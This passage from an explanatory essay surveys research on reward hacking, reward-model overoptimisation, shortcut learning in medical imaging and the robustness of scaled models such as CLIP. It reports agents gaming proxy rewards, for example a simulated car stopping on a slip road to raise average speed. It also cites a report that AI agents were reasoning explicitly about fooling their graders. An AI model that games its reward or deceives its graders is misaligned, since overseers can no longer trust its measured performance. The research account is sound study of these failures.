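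Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward when an agent follows some reference policy, such as ordinary human play. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The cleaning proxy is not hackable when the reference policy cleans one room. The boat race proxy presumably is, because ordinary players finish the race. This definition is closer to what designers worry about, but applying it requires knowing how the policy that maximises the proxy behaves, and usually nobody knows that in advance.

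### How far one can push a proxy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plotted this effect for language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgments to measure the result precisely would be too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

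They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far optimisation had moved the model's answers from where they started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

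best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The original model's average score is set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, among other things.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, the true score is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, where the slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero. Further optimisation lowers the score to 2.1 at d = 7 and to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than the original model's. The proxy score keeps rising over most of this range, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

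These constants are only for illustration, and the distances in the example are large for best-of-n. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 3 takes about 22,000 answers to each question, and d = 5 would take about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula on data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The formula held in that test, which is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the original data would be.

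Larger proxy models gave a smaller β and so a later, higher peak. More comparisons helped too, once there were at least about 2,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, provided the developer also doubles K. If K grows while M stays fixed, there is no information to guide the extra optimisation, and it may start to exploit the proxy's errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

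Random error in the proxy would not be enough to make the true score fall instead of just levelling off. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points above. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but true quality keeps rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a language model optimised against it will keep adding length after that has stopped helping.

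In that case the faulty objective is a network that has learned a shortcut. The reward model learned from the comparisons to reward length, for any of the reasons that lead a classifier to use grass, even though the designers never decided that it should. The language model then produced what the reward model scored highly. Leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the true score and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, as one would expect if training favours easy patterns.

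The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. A robot hand that fools its judge exploits the gap between the judge's verdict and what the judge wants. This set-up has no such gap, because it treats the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI agents were reasoning explicitly about how to fool their graders.

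### Sudden changes in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the true reward can drop abruptly as agents become more capable, without the warning a smooth curve would give. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained agents of different capability, mostly by varying the size of the network, and compared the proxy reward with the true one. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at some threshold.

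One agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there. This can raise the average speed. With invented numbers, if 20 cars on the motorway slow to 20 metres a second to let one in, the average over all 21 is 20. If the car stays put, the others can do 25 and the average rises to 500/21, or about 23.8, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

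A person who tested only the smaller networks would have concluded that average speed was a good reward. The reward was flawed from the start because stopping the car increased it, but the flaw had no effect until a network was capable enough to exploit it.

The count of five failures depends on how one defines the true reward. In the COVID setting, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues call this a failure because their true reward includes the political damage from acting before people can see the danger. In the insulin setting, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. This counts as a failure because the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, though some patients would prefer the lower risk. The three traffic cases are more convincing examples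 of failure.

Pan and colleagues found that hacking occurred even where the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated over the trained agent's runs, so the problem is not limited to badly chosen proxies. The car on the slip road is the one case where the correlation was negative, so it is a poor illustration of this point.

Gao and colleagues' results do not fit the idea that more capable agents always game more. When they optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, but they tried only these two sizes. It may also matter that Pan and colleagues trained their agents from scratch, so a larger network could reach strategies that a smaller one could not, whereas both language models could already write a long answer.

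### The goblins

In most of these cases, researchers built the flaw on purpose or noticed it within a single experiment. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a flaw through several generations of a very widely used product.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen both words a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this alarming. Mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. That personality produced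 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

That figure alone is weak evidence about training, because the instructions encouraged whimsy and people who choose a nerdy persona may ask about fantasy games more often. So OpenAI took answers produced during reinforcement learning and compared those with creature words to those without, on the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The designers wanted playfulness, but their reward had come to favour mentions of goblins, presumably because the two often went together.

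This accounts for goblins in the Nerdy personality, but they also turned up without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, although the reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions. Then the habit fed on itself. Answers produced in training went into the examples used to train later models, which made the word still more likely. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

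OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. OpenAI resorted to an instruction for its coding tool, Codex, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

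The evidence for the first step is good because the comparison held the task fixed. The evidence for the later steps is timing and what was in the data. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, or without the recycled answers, which would show how much each contributed. The flawed reward explains only where the habit began. It spread to conversations where no reward favoured goblins because of how the network generalised, much as with the agents that kept an old goal in a new maze.

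### When the objective is not to blame

The goblin reward rewarded something nobody wanted, but CoinRun's did not, so a flawed objective cannot explain the CoinRun failure. Some writers would disagree because they use the terms more broadly. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition the CoinRun designers misspecified the task by always putting the coin in the same place. Gao and colleagues note that even overfitting can be seen as a case of Goodhart's law, if the score on a finite set of examples is treated as the proxy.

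Rogero goes further and applies the term "reward hacking" to a medical classifier. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero argues that reward hacking can occur wherever one measure stands in for another.

That is true of all machine learning, because every network learns from a limited sample and its score on that sample always stands in for something else. If this is enough to call a failure reward hacking, then the star-and-moon network's failure was reward hacking too, and so was every other classifier's failure on new data. The term would still describe these failures, but we could no longer tell from it what caused them or what to change.

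This view stays useful if it is limited to cases where the designers would have withheld some of the reward had they watched all of the training and understood what was happening. They would have withheld the points for circling the lagoon, flipping the block, hiding behind the hand and crushing the aircraft. They would not have withheld any reward in CoinRun, or marked down the pneumonia networks for a correct diagnosis, even one that relied on the wrong part of the picture.

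The test also applies to a case that Lehman and colleagues class as a misspecified score. Researchers were evolving small neural networks that had to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat every second item and never make a mistake. The score rewarded eating food and leaving poison alone, as intended. The researchers fixed the problem by shuffling the order of the items, without having to change the score.

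## When is an unexpected pattern an error, and when is it knowledge?

In CoinRun and the boat race, the designers knew what the agent should have done, so they could recognise a mistake. Medical researchers are often less sure, because they train networks partly to find out what a scan contains. A pattern that surprises them may reflect how a hospital stores its files or a fact about the body that doctors had missed, and medicine has well-studied examples of both. The first view treats such patterns as real information, while the other three mostly treat them as failures.

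### Patterns that hold only in some hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

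The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. Knowing where an X-ray came from also helps on the combined test, because about 92% of its pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays were from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, would give an AUC halfway between those two shares, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

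A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from both systems. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. The pneumonia network could therefore have used this information, but the result doesn't show that it did. To test whether it did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each system varied.

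| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. With the full data, the network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays scored 0.815 in Indiana, better than networks trained on Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725) alone. So the evidence that using the hospital as a shortcut inflated the test score is stronger than the evidence that it made the network worse.

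DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a more extreme case. Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from datasets in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. The researchers copied this design with 408 positive images, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

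DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out what the network was using. The network became more likely to report COVID-19 when they gave an X-ray the style of left-right marker more common among positive images, and less likely when they made the reverse swap. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the answers less. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

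Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. That rules out only two shortcuts. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, though the drop alone does not show that a shortcut caused it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models.

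### Patterns that hold everywhere but mislead

Testing at another hospital does not expose every bad pattern. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network could improve its score on both datasets by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of the disease, but they did not measure how much it relied on sex or beam direction.

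Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. The tube is a good sign of a collapsed lung in any hospital. But patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung don't have a tube yet, so the network could classify them as healthy.

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project did not use them on patients. A less accurate method, whose rules people could read, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The neural networks had surely learned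 this too, and nobody could check what else they had learned.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. This explanation comes from the doctors on the project, who thought the rule linking asthma to fewer deaths was "probably" a true pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Testing the explanation directly would have meant withholding care from some asthmatics.

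Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that displays the effect of each feature as a graph, using records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. It found the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same cause. A doctor can repair such a model by setting the effect of asthma to zero or making it positive, but the repaired model would probably score lower when tested on the same kind of records, because the pattern is true in those records. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually get.

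### Patterns that people had not noticed

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated age to within 3.26 years on average and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs.

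The researchers describe their two test sets as independent, but the test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients, a British research study and an American screening service. Results elsewhere have been lower. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) describes another network whose accuracy at predicting sex fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, got an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed clinical population, which may simply have been harder to classify. Even these figures are well above chance, so the photographs contain information about sex.

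It is still unclear what that information is. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps that mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks than the one that scored 0.97. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used such maps only as a source of hypotheses:

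1. They trained a network to predict sex, using 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, and listed every difference that its heat maps and similar tools suggested.
2. They measured those features in 100 new photographs and kept the ones that differed between men and women.
3. They tested the remaining features on another 400 photographs.

Five differences survived. In men, the area around the optic disc was slightly darker and the blood vessels branched more. The largest difference, in the number of branching points, was d = 0.299 standard deviations. If a feature follows a bell curve in both sexes, then

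AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The number of branching points alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.58. All five features together would give about 0.65 if they were independent, though several of them measure much the same thing. They are far from explaining 0.97. An earlier set of hand-measured features reached 0.779 in young adults, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), but Delavari and colleagues point out that the researchers had tested about 40 features without correcting for chance findings.

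Recent work supports a real anatomical difference between men's and women's retinas but has not identified which difference the networks use. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) found that women have thinner retinas even after adjusting for eye length. It found no sex difference in the density of small blood vessels near the centre of the retina, and earlier studies of vessel density disagree. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), heat maps for women with diabetic eye disease highlighted the centre of the retina, while those for men highlighted the optic disc and the outer vessels. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive. The networks' predictions are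 therefore good evidence that a difference exists, but researchers cannot yet describe it in a way that a doctor could use.

### Patterns that could lead to unfair treatment

Radiologists widely assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on chest X-rays from hospitals the networks had not seen. They then tested whether other patient characteristics could explain this result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54 and disease labels at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined gave 0.65.

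The researchers also failed to find the information in any one part of the image. Networks usually did almost as well with only a ninth of the picture. They even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. But when the training set had equal rates of disease in each group, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the claim that disease plays little part. A smaller training set might explain that drop.

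Other kinds of scan have given different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at another institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. It suggests that the networks predicted known differences between the groups and inferred race from those. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, not a biological one, so a pattern that predicts it in many hospitals could reflect differences in how people live or how hospitals treat them.

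Earlier studies had found that networks reading chest X-rays wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. Gichoya and colleagues warn that recognising race could contribute to such differences. They also write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments do not show this. A network trained to recognise race shows that the images contain information about race, as Zech's network did for hospitals, but not that a network trained to find disease uses it.

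The retinal networks raise a similar concern. A cue to a patient's sex could be useful in research, but it could also affect a diagnosis without anyone noticing, so showing that the cue is accurate doesn't settle whether anyone should act on it.

### Artefacts that carry information

According to a philosophical argument about adversarial examples, an unexpected pattern can be an artefact, meaning a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Debates about such patterns often overlook this possibility and assume that a pattern is either a real feature of the world or meaningless noise. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. A listener who thinks the horn has changed is wrong, but one who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

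A closer parallel comes from signal processing, where engineers can approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Near a sudden jump, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heart recording, it might help someone time the heartbeats but mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

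On this argument, some non-robust features may be artefacts of how networks process images but still carry information about the class. Gorton and Lewis explain the faint deer pattern as a side effect of how networks store features, which would make it an artefact. This does not mean that every pattern people cannot see is an artefact. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see real differences, for example in a bird's plumage, that most people cannot. On this view, researchers should find out where a pattern comes from before discarding it or relying on it.

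One suggested test is to train several kinds of network on the same data and check whether the same pattern appears in all of them. This could show whether the pattern comes from the data or from one network's design, but not whether a pattern in the data reflects the disease or the scanners. DeGrave and colleagues tried two simpler models, which did no better at new hospitals than the large network, presumably because the images themselves differed between sources.

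### Does the relation survive an intervention?

A common criterion for a spurious correlation is causal. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where we observe X, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability if someone makes X happen. By this criterion, a correlation between X and Y is spurious if it disappears under intervention:

P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y)

In Zech and colleagues' data, an X-ray with Mount Sinai's metal token is much more likely to show pneumonia, but putting that token on NIH patients would not give them pneumonia.

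Taken literally, the criterion also rejects good evidence. Radiologists diagnose pneumonia from shadows on the lung, yet painting a shadow onto an X-ray makes nobody ill. The disease causes the shadow, so we should also ask whether the outcome produces the feature. Even both answers together do not settle whether a feature is useful:

| Feature and outcome | Does changing the feature change the outcome? | Does the outcome produce the feature? | Useful for the decision? |
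|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token, pneumonia | No | No | No |
| Shadow on the lung, pneumonia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Portable scanner, pneumonia | No | Yes | No |
| Chest tube, collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asthma, death from pneumonia | Yes | No | No |

The answers are the same for the shadow and the portable scanner. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, so serious pneumonia does lead to a portable scan. But a network that detects the scanner gives doctors no new information about how ill the patient was.

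With asthma, the result depends on which intervention one has in mind. If the doctors' explanation is right, asthma really does lower the death rate under current practice, because it gets patients into intensive care. The relation would survive an intervention on asthma, but not one on care. Suppose that 90% of asthmatics with pneumonia get intensive care, that 5% of them die, and that 25% of any group of asthmatics would die without it. Then

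P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.07

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.25

A network trained on hospital records learns the first number, which is what an insurer would want, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the second. The criterion works best when the intervention is the decision that the network will inform.

That intervention is often impossible. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical, and nobody can assign people a sex or a race. More records of the same kind do not solve the problem. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, prove that if a learner's reward depends only on X and Y, it cannot tell whether X affects Y or a hidden cause affects both. Their theorem is about reinforcement learning, but a classifier's loss has the same limitation.

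Expert judgment about what makes medical sense is an imperfect way to tell errors from knowledge. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) cites drugs that doctors gave to heart attack patients to prevent irregular heart rhythms. The mechanism was plausible, but the drugs increased deaths from those rhythms. A pattern can also sound absurd and still be true of the records, as the asthma rule was.

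Some uses don't require a causal relation. Poplin and colleagues also predicted heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator. Both figures are imprecise because the test set included only 150 such events. If the result holds up, a clinic could use the photographs to choose whom to examine first without knowing why they predict heart disease. Treating the blood vessels to prevent heart attacks would require evidence that changing them lowers the risk. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* (2026) still lists that causal link as needing further research.

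## Do larger models and more data remove unintended patterns?

For the cow and camel photographs, the best classifier gave the background a weight of 2.94 and the shape 2.20. A million more photographs of the same kind would not change either weight, but more varied photographs could. If the background indicated the correct animal 80% of the time instead of 95%, its weight would fall to 1.39, and the best classifier would rely on shape when the two disagreed. A larger network might also come to favour shape by recognising shapes more accurately. At 97% accuracy, the shape's weight would be 3.48, which is more than the background's original 2.94.

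More data, more varied data and a larger network can have different effects, though people call all three "scale". More varied data should help less if the unwanted pattern holds in nearly all the data anyone could collect, or if training strongly favours that pattern.

### Ordinary and shifted accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary and shifted accuracy across more than 3,000 trained models. They stretched both scales with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ, and on many datasets the models then fell close to a straight line:

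Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

For 219 models, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a second ImageNet test set that other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

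With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy gets 69% on the shifted test, and one with 97.7% gets 93.3%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 4. Scale helps here only by raising ordinary accuracy, since a small model with the same ordinary accuracy would do just as well on the shifted test.

If only some of these networks had relied on a shortcut that the shift broke, models with equal scores on the ordinary data should have scored very differently on the shifted data. Many researchers have therefore taken the line relating the two scores as a sign that harmful correlations are rare in practice.

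Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. On slides of breast cancer tissue, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, the level of random guessing, and 95% at a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the relation can reverse. When models were trained on coloured digits with enough wrong labels, those that were more accurate on the ordinary test were less accurate on the shifted one. The reversal disappeared when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels, which agrees with the earlier evidence that memorisation helps preserve shortcuts.

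Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages conceal many more exceptions. They searched shifted test sets for large groups of examples on which models with better ordinary accuracy tended to have worse shifted accuracy, then checked each group on models not used in the search. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86, but on 55,000 of them it was −0.60. Random groups kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the groups found by the search were not simply collections of hard cases.

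A correlation shows the direction of a change, not its size. The 55,000 X-rays make up 77% of the set, so overall accuracy can rise only if accuracy on the other 23% rises by more than three points for every point lost on the 77%. The losses on the larger group may therefore be small, but they could still matter to the patients in it, since it contained more people with certain conditions of the lung lining.

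### Variety and CLIP

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. It can sort photographs into categories without further training, by comparing each photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, whereas CLIP loses about 6. It was one of the first models to rise well above the line, by an amount that researchers call effective robustness:

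effective robustness = shifted accuracy − accuracy that the line predicts

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including the number and variety of its training images and its use of language. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs with their text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both networks stayed close to the line for ImageNet models, so language alone had not improved robustness.

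They also did the reverse with 15 million captioned web images. They trained a network on the images alone, then used the captions only to look up class names. It did about as well as a network trained in CLIP's way. Training on a random part of a dataset was already known to lower accuracy without changing effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage came almost entirely from more varied images. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to use such images without labelling them by hand.

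This is good evidence for the third view, with two reservations. First, the network trained on Flickr text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, far below CLIP, so the comparison is weak evidence about highly accurate models. Second, a varied training collection may contain pictures much like those in the "shifted" test. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that a widely used set of corrupted ImageNet pictures resembles LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, more closely than a newly designed set of distortions does. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from training on similar pictures. Such robustness is still useful in deployment, but it gives less reason to expect good results on pictures unlike any on the web.

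### Backgrounds again

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test from photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They chose backgrounds where one CLIP model did well and others where it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. The table shows how other CLIP models did across all the animals.

| Network | Training images | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop |
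|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | OpenAI, 400 million | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| Smaller | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Smaller | DFN, 2 billion, filtered for quality | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| Largest | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Five times as many images did not help, but better-selected images and a larger network did. The drop was 20.0 points for the smaller network and 10.6 for the larger one. A little over half of that improvement would be expected from the larger network's higher accuracy, because its drop would have been 14.5 points if it had followed a line with a = 1 through the smaller network's scores.

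It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) masked different regions of the same photographs to find which ones most influenced each answer. It attributed only 6.2% of errors on the easier photographs and 7.3% on the harder ones to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may undercount errors caused by backgrounds, because grass could tip a close decision between two cats even when the animal influences the answer most.

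Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes into 20 settings each. Among three networks trained on LAION's 2 billion images, accuracy rose with size from 59.7% to 61.6%. The background caused 16.9% of the smallest network's errors and 17.8% of the largest's. Multiplied by the error rates, these shares come to 6.8% of all images for both networks, so the largest network's higher accuracy did not come from making fewer background errors.

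*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared larger with smaller models in 26 cases. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Two tests of bias measured accuracy on the group each model handled worst. Compared with the smaller models, the larger ones scored an average of 0.6 points lower on the portraits in CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, where several misleading cues can occur together, though results varied widely between models. More training data was associated with better results on all three tests, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. However, datasets of different sizes often also differ in how their images were selected, so the extra images may not be the cause of the improvement.

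### Shape and texture

Smaller convolutional networks classify mainly by texture, which was cited earlier as evidence that training favours easy patterns. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their very large model came closer to the human balance between shape and texture than any earlier model. So the preference for texture is not a fixed property of deep learning.

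The cause of the increased preference for shape is less clear, because very large models are usually also trained on very large datasets. Larger size alone does not guarantee a stronger preference. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that a CLIP model with 8 billion parameters had a significantly weaker shape preference than one with 5 billion, although the larger model was more accurate. Among CLIP models, convolutional networks also relied on shape much less than transformers did, so architecture still affects shape preference when models are trained on web-scale data.

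### Traces of the camera

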